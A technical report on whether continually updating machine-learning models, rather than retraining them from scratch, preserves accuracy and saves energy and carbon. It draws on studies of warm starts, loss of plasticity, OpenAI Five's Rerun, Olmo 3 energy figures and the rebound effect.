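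The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on unseen images. SGD and Adam are two common rules for turning the calculated changes into weight updates. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | SGD, random weights (%) | SGD, warm start (%) | Adam, random weights (%) | Adam, warm start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
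| SVHN | 89.4 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |

The warm start lowered accuracy by up to 6.4 points, but by almost nothing on the easiest dataset when training with Adam. Logistic regression, a simple model whose training problem has no misleading local solutions, lost very little. When images arrived 1,000 at a time and the network trained on all the images so far after each addition, the accuracy gap widened as the data accumulated.

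Ash and Adams found that penalizing large weights narrowed the accuracy gap but did not close it. Stopping the first stage early helped little, because a few passes over the first half of the data were enough to reduce final accuracy. They also tested combinations of four batch sizes and three learning rates. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but took about as long to train. Their final weights had little in common with their starting weights, which suggests that they had largely relearned the task. A developer who tunes a warm start until the accuracy recovers may therefore lose the saving.

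Their own remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes the weights before each new round of training:

new starting weight = λ × old weight + small random number

This is an ordinary warm start when λ is 1 and there is no noise, and a fresh start when λ is 0. A warm-started network already fits the old images, so they produce only small corrections while the new images produce large ones. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident in all its answers, which evens out the corrections but hardly changes the answers themselves.

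In the test with 1,000 images at a time, λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of training from scratch and took much less time. Smaller values could give higher accuracy, but training took longer. The developer can use λ to trade computation against accuracy.

These experiments used no learning-rate schedule and no data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). Both are standard, and their absence partly explains the low accuracies in the table. The gap also depends on the amount of new data. When Ash and Adams moved a network from one dataset to a small part of another, the warm start often helped, but training from scratch often did better once there were enough new images. This is consistent with the good results of pretrained networks on small image collections.

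Later results are more favourable to warm starts. The method by Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, which includes a similar adjustment of the weights, matched training from scratch in less time.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this with a long sequence of small tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Each task was to tell two ImageNet categories apart, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images. The network was tested only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower its score.

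With a well-chosen learning rate, the network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Results were similar for many network designs and learning rates. Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they almost never responded to any image.

A second experiment is closer to a real series of updates. An 18-layer network learned CIFAR-100 five categories at a time, training at each stage on all the images of all the categories so far. The researchers compared it with a network they restarted from random weights at each stage. Up to the eighth stage, at 40 categories, the reused network was more accurate. It then fell behind, and by the twentieth stage it was 5% less accurate. A developer who stopped testing after five updates would have concluded that reuse was better.

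Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which resets a few of the least useful units to random values during training. It scores each unit by a running average of

size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

A reset unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it does not disturb what the network already computes, and it cannot be reset again for a set number of training steps. In the final layer of 512 units, the method replaced only about one unit every 200 steps. It removed the loss of plasticity in both experiments. Shrink and perturb preserved plasticity on the pairs of categories, but on CIFAR-100 it only reduced the loss of plasticity.

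The reused network trained for 200 epochs at every stage, the same as the restarted one, so the experiment shows equal accuracy but no energy saving. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its results over the whole sequence. They treated all the methods alike, but a developer who must choose settings before the updates arrive might get worse results.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Dohare and colleagues note that a systematic study of them would cost too much, and that the problem may not occur over a small number of tasks. In the simulation of web crawls, the model without replay still did better on current text, averaged over more than a hundred updates, than the July 2024 retrained model. This is evidence against a severe loss, though the updated model had also trained on twice as many tokens.

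### Overtraining

Continued pretraining adds tokens to a model that may already have seen trillions. This normally improves the base model, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it can make the model worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an earlier 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each in the same way to follow instructions.

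The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but the last 0.7 trillion, which took 23% of the training computation, made it perform worse after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the one fine-tuned from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% lower on general tests such as ARC, a set of school science questions. It scored about the same as a model with half as much pretraining.

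The saved copies came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so each was saved at a different rate, which could have distorted the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained many small models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more harm to models that had trained on more tokens, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. The gains from more pretraining outweighed this added fragility only up to a point.

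A simplified mathematical model suggests why. In a two-layer linear network, pretraining learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If σₙ is the strength of the nth feature, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise, learning that feature raises the loss after the disturbance once

σₙ < 2dγ²

Each new feature helps less than the last but adds another part of the network that noise can damage. Real language models are not linear, so this explains how the effect could arise but does not predict when it will.

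The researchers did not see the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, against 3,000 for the smaller model. They leave open whether it would appear with longer training. Many small models are now trained for much longer. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A developer who keeps updating a small model should therefore test it after fine-tuning as well as before.

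Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, or with a penalty on large changes to the weights, can delay the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. A lower learning rate also requires more computation. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that, at small learning rates, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss was inversely proportional to the rate, so halving the rate doubled the steps.

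According to the same 2026 study, this happens because a small model trained for a long time runs out of spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Among models pretrained to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. Replay removed most of the forgetting and let the models train at a high learning rate, so it can save time as well as protect accuracy. Most of these models were very small, so it is unknown how many tokens per parameter a commercial model could train on before reaching its limit.

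The replay method affected how much general knowledge the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model forgot as it learned to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The researchers replayed text from Olmo 3's training data because Llama's own is secret. Ordinary next-word training on this text made the model forget more than no replay at all, but penalising changes in its predictions on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting. This difference showed up on a fixed set of general tests and would not have appeared on a Verilog test alone.

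### Giving every method the same computation

Many continual-learning methods look good partly because they use more computation than the methods they are compared with. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) removed this advantage in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* by limiting the computation for each update. They let every method keep all the old images, since storage is cheap.

The main test started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, then added 1.2 million images from 1,000 new categories over 20 updates. Each update allowed 400 training steps of 1,500 images, enough to cover 25 to 50% of the images stored so far. A second test used photographs of landmarks in the order people had uploaded them, with 100 steps per update.

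Methods that needed extra computation got fewer training steps. Those using distillation, the penalty that keeps iCaRL's outputs close to those of an earlier copy of the network, got two thirds of the full number. Methods that run images through the network to choose the most useful ones got half. Methods that correct the final layer add almost no computation, so they got the full number.

The baseline was simple replay, which trains on images drawn evenly from all the categories seen so far. The table compares it with one of the best distillation methods, using accuracy averaged over the 20 updates.

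| Test | Simple replay (%) | Replay with distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet categories, images in random order | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| New ImageNet categories, one group after another | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Landmarks in order of upload | 35.7 | 26.4 |

No method consistently beat simple replay. Choosing images by an elaborate calculation did worse than drawing them at random, because the calculation used up half the computing budget. The pattern held when the researchers divided the landmark photographs into 50 or 200 updates. On the landmarks, distillation finished 11.4 points behind simple replay with 40 steps per update and 3.9 points behind with 400, so the elaborate methods come closest when computation is plentiful and developers need them least.

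Replay was still essential, since training only on the newest images made the network forget the original ImageNet categories. Drawing equal numbers of images from each category still gained 2.5 points on average over drawing at random in the random-order test. Training only the final layer of a pretrained network also became competitive when the pretraining was good enough. This method got three times as many training steps because it skips most of the backward pass. It finished 23.7 points behind training the whole network when both used ImageNet pretraining, and 9.5 points behind when both were also pretrained on a billion Instagram images. With only its final layer trained, the network that had also been pretrained on Instagram images beat the ImageNet-only network trained in full by 8.1 points on average.

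Prabhu and colleagues also compared the methods with a model trained on all the data so far, using the combined budget of all the updates to date. In the random-order test, every continual method scored below this model. At the twentieth update, the model had used the same total computation as the twenty continual updates, so a developer who needed only the final model would have done better to wait and train once. Training such a model after every update would take 210 update budgets, compared with 20 for a continual method.

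The study counted training steps and did not measure energy. It also did not include methods such as RanPAC that calculate the classifier directly.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The most detailed comparison of a model repeatedly altered during training with one trained from scratch comes from OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. It beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI kept training one model for ten months while the model's design and the game itself changed.

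The team made more than twenty major changes, about one every two weeks. Some added inputs or actions, some followed new versions of the game, and some enlarged the network, which grew from 43 million to 159 million parameters. Retraining from scratch each time would have taken too long. The last new version of the game arrived eight days before the match against the champions.

The team called its method surgery. When it added units to a layer, it gave them random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so the enlarged network at first played exactly as before. Weights for new inputs also started at zero. After each surgery, the team kept the learning rate at zero for several hours while the rest of the system adjusted. It added new game features to a small share of practice games and raised that share slowly, because a sudden change could force the model to relearn much of its strategy.

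After the match, the team trained a second model, Rerun, from random weights using the final version of everything. The table gives the computation in petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations).

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 180 days, spread over 10 months | 2 months |
| Computation | 770 ± 50 by the match, 820 ± 50 in total | 150 ± 5 |
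| Major changes during training | More than 20 | None |
| Skill | Beat the world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 public games | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun became more skilled than OpenAI Five with less than a fifth of the computation, and it was still improving when the team stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off. On this evidence, a model that developers have altered many times can end up much less skilled than one trained from scratch, and further training may not close the gap.

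The case for reuse depends on how many restarts it replaced. The next table assumes that each restart would have used the same resources as Rerun.

| Way of working | Computation (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|
| One fresh run, with the final design known in advance | 150 |
| One model altered throughout | 820 |
| One model altered throughout, then a fresh run at the end | 970 |
| A fresh run after each of 20 changes | 3,000 |

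Reuse took about a quarter of the computation of 20 fresh runs, so it would have broken even at between five and six. Berner and colleagues say they would probably have made fewer changes if each had meant a restart, so the real saving was smaller than the table shows. Reuse also meant that they always had a skilled model to experiment on, which they needed for testing features that mattered only in expert play.

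Rerun was possible only because of what the team had learned from OpenAI Five, including which settings to change and when. The third row is therefore the fairest account of how the better model was produced, and the computation it lists is still only a third of that needed for 20 fresh runs.

The fivefold difference between the two models is an unreliable measure of the harm done by surgery. OpenAI Five's total includes experiments with settings that the team later reversed. Its batches were also up to three times as large as Rerun's. In a small test, batches eight times as large made training only about 2.5 times as fast, so some of the extra computation shortened training without improving the model's play. The figures also cover only the GPUs that adjusted the weights, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Other GPUs chose the moves and ordinary processors ran the games, so the ratio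 of energy use could be different.

The altered model did keep 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment, because the surgery tools could not easily remove parts. When a team member set those numbers to zero, the model won about 55% of games against its unmodified self, an improvement that months of training had not produced. Dohare and colleagues found that a simulated walking robot lost plasticity when trained with the PPO algorithm. OpenAI Five also learned with PPO, so loss of plasticity may have contributed to the plateau, though nobody tested this.

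The order of the changes sometimes helped. When the team trained a fresh model with all the game's items available from the start, a sword that players drop when they die caused the model's performance to decline. Training recovered only when the team banned the sword. OpenAI Five, which encountered the sword late, after it had learned to play as a team, did not have this problem.

### Where updated models have matched retrained ones

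Whether an updated model is less accurate than a retrained one depends on the measure. For each measure, the table gives the largest scale at which researchers compared the two.

| Measure | Largest comparison | Result for the updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting general web text | 3 billion parameters, 113 updates | Equal on old text and better on current text than a series of retrained models |
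| Average score on general tasks | 10 billion parameters, one update | Nearly equal on average, but nine points lower on MMLU |
| Classifying images, with all old images kept | Small image networks | Equal or better with the right remedies |
| Classifying images, with most of the network frozen | 80 million parameters, up to 20 updates | About 2 to 8 points lower |
| Playing Dota 2 | 159 million parameters, over 20 changes | Far weaker |

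The result for web text is the strongest because it covers many updates and a proper series of retrained models, but it concerns perplexity. Li and colleagues had difficulty finding versions of their dated tests that measured correct answers and gave a clear signal at that scale, so equal perplexity does not show that the models would answer questions about recent events equally well. On the fixed general tasks, where the team did count correct answers, the updated models were still slightly behind.

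The result at 10 billion parameters is weaker evidence because it comes from a single run of each model. The evidence of equal accuracy is good for the image networks that kept all their old data, but only some of the experiments also saved computation.

The language-model comparisons also used base models, before post-training. The overtraining results show that post-training can change which of two models performs better, so a developer who plans to release an assistant should put the updated and retrained models through the same post-training before comparing them.

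## Working out the net saving in energy and carbon

An update that passes the accuracy tests may still save less energy than its developer claims. Most claims compare only the two training runs, but an update also involves experiments, data handling and sometimes extra work at every request. The full account is

net saving = (full run + its development) − (update run + its development + data selection + storage of old data + periodic full retraining) − extra energy per request × number of requests

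Every term is in kilowatt-hours and covers the same period, such as one release or one year. Post-training takes about the same energy with retraining or continual learning, so including it does not change the kilowatt-hours saved, but it lowers the percentage saved.

### A worked example

Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used 1,423 MWh. If its developer released new versions regularly and continued pretraining cut the average energy per release by a factor of 2.6, each release would use about 547 MWh on average. The factor is Li and colleagues' ratio of token counts for models less than a tenth this size, and nobody has confirmed it at 32 billion parameters.

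The example makes these further assumptions:

- Development takes 68.5% of all pretraining compute, as it did for Olmo 3, and uses as much energy per GPU-hour as the final run. That gives 1,423 × 0.685 ÷ 0.315, or about 3,095 MWh. Olmo 3's share covers its 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models together, so applying it to the larger one alone is a simplification.
- The developer picks old text for replay at random, which takes almost no energy.
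- The 6 trillion tokens of old text take up about 24 terabytes, at four bytes each. Three copies on six hard drives, each drawing 10 watts, would use about 0.5 MWh a year, which is too little to affect the result.
- The update keeps the model's design, so each request uses the same energy as before.

The table shows how the saving changes with the treatment of development and of periodic full retraining.

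| Situation | Full retraining (MWh per release) | Updating (MWh per release) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing recipe reused, no new experiments | 1,423 | 547 | 62% |
| Same development needed for every release | 4,518 | 3,642 | 19% |
| One round of development shared by seven releases | 1,865 | 989 | 47% |
| Existing recipe reused, one release in seven fully retrained | 1,423 | 672 | 53% |
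| Existing recipe for full retraining, new experiments for updating | 1,423 | 3,642 | None; 2.6 times as much energy |

The first three rows show the same saving, 876 MWh per release, divided by different totals. That saving is about 7% of the 12.3 GWh for the whole Olmo 3 project. A percentage saving therefore means little without the total it is based on.

The last row is a real risk for a team that already knows how to retrain its model and has to learn how to update it. Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Training*, used a formula that applies here. They pretrained part of a network once, reused it for later tasks, and calculated how many reuses would repay the initial energy:

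reuses needed = energy of the one-off investment ÷ energy saved by each reuse

If developing the update method took 3,095 MWh and each release saved 876 MWh, the total savings would exceed the energy used in development at the fourth release. A developer who expects to make only one or two updates could use at most 876 or 1,752 MWh, respectively, on new experiments without increasing total energy use.

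Differences in tuning can also distort the comparison. Geißler and colleagues trained the same networks with 16 combinations of batch size and learning rate, on three types of GPU, until accuracy stopped improving. The best combination usually used less than 20% of the energy of the worst. This fivefold difference is larger than the 2.6-fold saving in the example, so comparing a carefully tuned update with a badly tuned full retraining could show a saving unrelated to continual learning.

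Extra inference energy is zero in this example, but even a small amount would matter. A method that added 1% to the energy of each request would cancel the 876 MWh saving once the model had used about 88 GWh to answer requests, which is 62 times the energy used for its original pretraining.

### The cost of choosing the data

A developer can shorten an update by training only on the most useful text, but finding that text takes computation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a detailed count of this computation in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They updated TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on medical papers and abstracts, training only small layers added to it.

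Their method works in four steps:

1. Train the added layers briefly on medical text, to get a realistic starting point.
2. Estimate how important each of the added weights is to the model's general knowledge. This is the same kind of estimate that elastic weight consolidation uses.
3. Run each candidate document through the model, drop those that it finds far too easy or too hard to predict, and calculate how each remaining document would change the weights.
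4. Choose documents whose changes do not duplicate one another, counting changes to important weights and changes to little-used weights separately.

The model updated with 1 billion tokens chosen this way did better than one trained on 10 billion tokens with ordinary replay, in which 30% of the tokens were general text. Its average score on medical questions rose by 3.0 points, while the replay model's fell by 2.0. Its scores on general tests fell by 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the replay model.

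| Method | Training tokens (billions) | Operations (10¹⁸) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 10 | 62.1 | 271.4 |
| Selected text | 4 | 35.5 | 184.0 |
| Selected text | 1 | 10.9 | 69.3 |

The smallest update used ten times fewer training tokens than replay, but only 5.7 times fewer operations and 3.9 times fewer GPU-hours. An update with 4 billion selected tokens used 2.5 times fewer tokens than replay and 1.5 times fewer GPU-hours. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their token count "does not by itself establish lower total compute".

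The saving in operations is smaller than the saving in tokens because the method processes documents that it then discards. The saving in GPU-hours is smaller still because the selection steps handle documents one at a time, which leaves the chips less busy. Estimating the weights' importance ran at less than a quarter of the speed of ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues did not measure energy, but GPUs draw less power when they are less busy, so the energy saving was probably between 3.9-fold and 5.7-fold.

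The published figures also suggest when selection stops saving GPU time. The first two steps took about 31 GPU-hours regardless of how much text the team chose. After that, each billion selected tokens took about 38 GPU-hours to choose and train on, compared with 27 for a billion tokens of ordinary replay. If the method had needed more than about 6.3 billion tokens to match replay on 10 billion, it would have used more GPU time than replay.

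These totals leave out the experiments behind the method. The team tested 13 combinations of four settings, using 4 billion tokens for each. Training alone would have taken about 1,400 GPU-hours, and each 1-billion-token update saves about 200, so it would take seven updates to offset the tuning. The comparison is also with replay, not full retraining, and covers a single subject.

Some selection methods use less energy. Suppose the developer in the worked example scored two candidate passages for each one used, with a single forward pass of the full model per candidate. The two forward passes would add about two thirds to the update's energy, or 365 MWh, and reduce the saving on the runs alone from 62% to 36%. A smaller scoring model would add less energy.

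### Turning the energy into carbon

Saving 876 MWh avoids 291 tonnes of CO₂e with Austin's electricity, or 44 tonnes on the low-carbon grid from the earlier Olmo 3 estimate. The update also uses about 646,000 fewer GPU-hours, which cuts embodied emissions by about 8 tonnes in either case.

Those 8 tonnes are partly an accounting convention. The factory has already emitted the carbon by the time the GPU is first used, and using it for fewer hours does not undo that. The saving is real only if the company later buys fewer chips.

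The electricity figure is approximate too, because it uses the grid's average carbon intensity. When a data centre uses less power, grid operators reduce the output of particular power plants, often gas-fired ones. The actual reduction in emissions can therefore be larger or smaller than this estimate.

### Moving updates to cleaner regions and hours

Location can affect emissions more than the update method does. In the worked example, electricity for the 547 MWh update would emit 182 tonnes in Austin. Full retraining on the low-carbon grid would emit only 71 tonnes, despite using 2.6 times as much energy. Running the update on the low-carbon grid would cut emissions to 27 tonnes.

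*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes Google's 2024 environmental report, which says that better methods can cut the energy used to train a model by up to 100 times and the emissions by up to 1,000 times. The extra factor of ten in emissions must come from something other than using less energy, such as cleaner electricity. These are best cases, and the quoted wording does not show how often Google achieves them.

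Carbon-aware scheduling moves work between regions as the supply of clean electricity changes. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, suggest it as one way to spread the environmental burden. They cite a 2022 study by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, which tracked the emissions of cloud computing jobs over time and found that the choice of region had the largest effect, though the time of day also had a notable one.

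Scheduling training for hours when electricity is cleaner helps short runs most. On 1,024 GPUs, the original Olmo 3 pretraining would take about 43 days, so it would run through day and night whenever it started. An update on 0.6 trillion tokens of new text would still take more than four days. But Li and colleagues' updates of a 3-billion-parameter model took about 40 GPU-hours each, or about five hours on a server with eight GPUs. A developer could delay such an update until a sunny or windy afternoon.

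A developer can also pause a longer run whenever the electricity is dirty, but the GPUs then stand idle. If they worked only eight hours a day, the embodied emissions per working hour would triple, from 0.013 to 0.039 kg. The electricity for one GPU-hour of Olmo 3 pretraining in Austin emits about 0.45 kg, and the extra 0.026 kg is about 6% of that. Pausing there would therefore reduce total emissions only if the electricity used in the working hours were at least 6% cleaner than average. On the low-carbon grid, it would have to be 38% cleaner. Both thresholds would be higher if the idle servers kept drawing power.

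Two conditions can remove the benefit altogether:

- The data centre is always full. Moving an update to the cleanest hours then pushes another job into the dirtier ones, and total emissions stay the same.
- The data centre generates its own power from gas. Its carbon intensity hardly changes during the day. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in April 2026, estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

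The IEA also suggests that grid operators could offer faster connections to data centres that agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. This would give companies a commercial reason to make training easy to pause, and updates would suit this because a delay of a few hours rarely matters. None of the update experiments described earlier tested moving the work, so it is uncertain how much this would save in practice.

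### Training and inference in total AI electricity

Even a large saving on training may be a small share of AI's total energy use. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's latest report on the subject, puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 485 TWh, or 1.5% of world electricity demand. Use by data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50% that year, compared with 17% for all data centres. Spencer and Singh project that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030.

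The IEA considers that inference now accounts for most of AI's energy use. According to its 2026 report, as quoted in the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*, the balance has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". The quotation gives no percentages, and companies rarely publish a breakdown. Google has reported that the energy used by a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in one year, but this does not show the total energy used by all requests.

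By the earlier rough estimate, OpenAI's final training runs used 0.6 TWh in 2025, about 5% of the company's electricity. Cutting the energy of every final run by a factor of 2.6 would have saved about 3% of the company's total.

OpenAI appears to have spent more on research than on serving users, while the IEA describes the opposite balance for AI as a whole. Both can be true because most organisations that use AI run models that someone else has trained. Training can also outweigh use for a small model that its owner updates often but uses little, such as a classifier of machine parts in a workshop.

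The boundary between training and inference has also become less clear. Morrison and colleagues point out that generating practice answers, which took 87% of the post-training energy of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, is the same kind of computation as serving users. An estimate of "training energy" could therefore include or leave out a large amount of computation, depending on how the company classifies it.

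Spencer and Singh report that the energy needed for a typical AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. They estimate that answering all of the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, reasoning at length or working through a task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query, and the number of users is growing quickly. Total energy use has risen even though a typical task takes less.

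### The rebound argument

Some researchers think total energy use is rising partly because each task uses less energy. In the rebound effect, an efficiency gain makes something cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use cancels some or all of the saving. The extreme case, in which total energy use rises, is called Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

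Luccioni and colleagues apply this argument to AI in general. By the same reasoning, a company that pays less for each model update might update more often, keep more models current or train larger ones. In the worked example, full retraining takes 2.6 times as much energy as updating, so a company that switched to updating and made more than 2.6 times as many updates would use more energy than before.

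The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is how strongly the number of updates responds to their cost. If cost is proportional to energy and each update becomes r times cheaper,

new total energy ÷ old total energy = r^(elasticity − 1)

The table applies this to two versions of the worked example. In the first, the company needs only the training run, so r is 2.6. In the second, every update also needs the same development as a full retraining, so r is 1.24.

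| Elasticity | Change in total energy, run only | Change in total energy, run and development |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same number of updates) | −62% | −19% |
| 0.5 | −38% | −10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +61% | +11% |

The elasticity of demand for model updates is unknown. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for computing is elastic and that reasoning models remove a natural limit on it, the finite supply of human-written text. Models that learn from their own practice can use as much computation as a company can afford.

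Several findings are consistent with a rebound effect. Luccioni and colleagues note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although each generation was more efficient. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds that better hardware and algorithms seem to have increased demand for computing as developers pursued better results, and cites earlier evidence of a rebound at Facebook. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls the rebound effect one of the best-supported ways in which AI creates environmental risk.

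These trends do not show what would have happened without the efficiency gains. Investment in AI grew for many reasons, including competition between companies, and computing might have grown almost as fast with less efficient chips. Luccioni and colleagues concede that it is hard to separate growth that AI caused from growth that would have happened anyway, and that Jevons' paradox can oversimplify how efficiency, growth and behaviour interact.

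Critics of the rebound argument note that a small rebound still leaves a net saving (Michigan Public, 2025). People with fuel-efficient cars may drive more, but they can still burn less fuel overall. David Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink as hardware, models and data centres improved. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet pointed out in 2021 that alarming forecasts of computing's energy use during the dot-com boom did not come true, partly because data centres became much more efficient.

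Recent figures on total energy use support the rebound argument, though they do not establish what caused the increase. AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. However, that figure includes inference, and Patterson's prediction was about training. Luccioni and colleagues also reply to Koomey and Masanet that AI need not follow the same course as earlier technologies.

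For an individual update, the net saving depends mainly on what limits the developer's computing. Spencer and Singh describe shortages of grid connections and advanced chips, and expect a shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027. A large AI company facing these shortages keeps its chips busy all the time. If an update takes fewer GPU-hours, the company uses the spare hours for another experiment, and its electricity use hardly changes. The extra research is valuable, but the company's emissions do not fall.

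A manufacturer that updates a part classifier on a desktop computer needs an update when a new part arrives. Reducing the computing per update does not make new parts arrive more often, so the computer finishes sooner and most of the saving remains.

A company that wants to be sure of a saving can set a yearly energy limit for updates and lower it when a more efficient method becomes available. Governments can have a similar effect by raising the price of energy or carbon. Luccioni and colleagues cite evidence that such policies have limited some rebound effects, but say that proposals such as a carbon tax on data centres remain marginal in the debate.

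### Measuring energy over many updates

Most studies measure the energy of a single experiment, which can be a poor guide to the cost of keeping a model current. Paz-Ruza, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *A robust methodology for long-term sustainability evaluation of Machine Learning models*, propose an audit that simulates the model's working life:

1. Feed the data to the model one example at a time, and make it predict each answer before it sees the correct one.
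2. Retrain the model on all the data so far whenever the number of examples has grown by 50%, starting at 100. A model that can learn from single examples updates after each one.
3. At each of these points, record the total emissions so far, including those from predictions, and the accuracy on the latest 10,000 examples.

The researchers compared this audit with two common shortcuts on nine datasets, covering classification, regression, recommendation and anomaly detection. The first shortcut measures one training run and one test. The second, ten-fold cross-validation, trains the model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. Measuring a single run severely underestimated the long-term emissions, and cross-validation overestimated them.

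Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If training energy is proportional to the amount of data, and each run is 1.5 times as large as the last, all the runs together use about three times as much energy as the final one:

1 + 1/1.5 + 1/1.5² + … = 3

A single run therefore accounts for only about a third of the training energy. Ten-fold cross-validation uses about nine times as much energy as one run on all the data, or three times the true total. If a developer retrained more often than at every 50% increase in data, a single run would account for an even smaller share.

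Shortcuts were also erratic for neural networks, because training stops when accuracy stops improving, which can happen early in one run and late in the next. Adding up many runs smooths out these differences. In the audit, some models' emissions also rose steeply as data accumulated, with little or no gain in accuracy, which a single measurement would have missed.

The method assumes that correct answers arrive immediately, that the developer can store all the data, and that the data do not drift. Drift is the main reason for updating many models, so an audit of continual learning would need datasets that change over time. Paz-Ruza and colleagues tested mostly small models and used CodeCarbon, which tends to underestimate energy use.

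### What a credible claim should report

Anyone who claims that an update method saves energy should publish enough for a reader to fill in the full account:

- the full-retraining schedule that the updates replace, and how much tuning each method received
- measured kilowatt-hours and GPU-hours for each run, with the measuring tool and the equipment it left out
- PUE and location-based carbon intensity, listed separately from the energy
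- development compute for both methods, including failed runs
- the energy used to select, generate and store data
- energy per request before and after the update, and the expected number of requests
- running totals of energy, with accuracy on old and new data, after every update and any full retraining
- the number of updates made per year before and after the company adopted the method, which would reveal a rebound

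This is less work than it may seem. Morrison and colleagues produced most of these figures for Olmo 3, a project with many stages and several models. They suggest that a developer who cannot provide the details should at least publish development compute as a multiple of the compute used in the final run.

Existing standards cover only part of the list. Spain's UNE 0086:2025, a standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, counts energy used in development, training and inference, converts it to carbon with local factors, and adds a share of manufacturing emissions. Paz-Ruza and colleagues identify several gaps in it. It treats training and inference as separate stages, which does not fit a model that keeps learning while in use. It requires figures such as emissions per epoch, which do not apply to many kinds of model. It also leaves developers to decide how to measure the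 long-term environmental impact of updates.

Reporting is also mostly voluntary. A group of countries and 37 AI companies formed the Coalition for Sustainable AI at a 2025 summit in Paris, partly to develop standards for measuring and reporting energy use. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* argues that voluntary commitments will miss much of AI's environmental impact, and that governments should require companies to report it. What companies had to report would matter as much as the requirement itself. In the worked example with new development for each release, companies required to report only the final training run would report 547 of the 3,642 MWh, or 15%.
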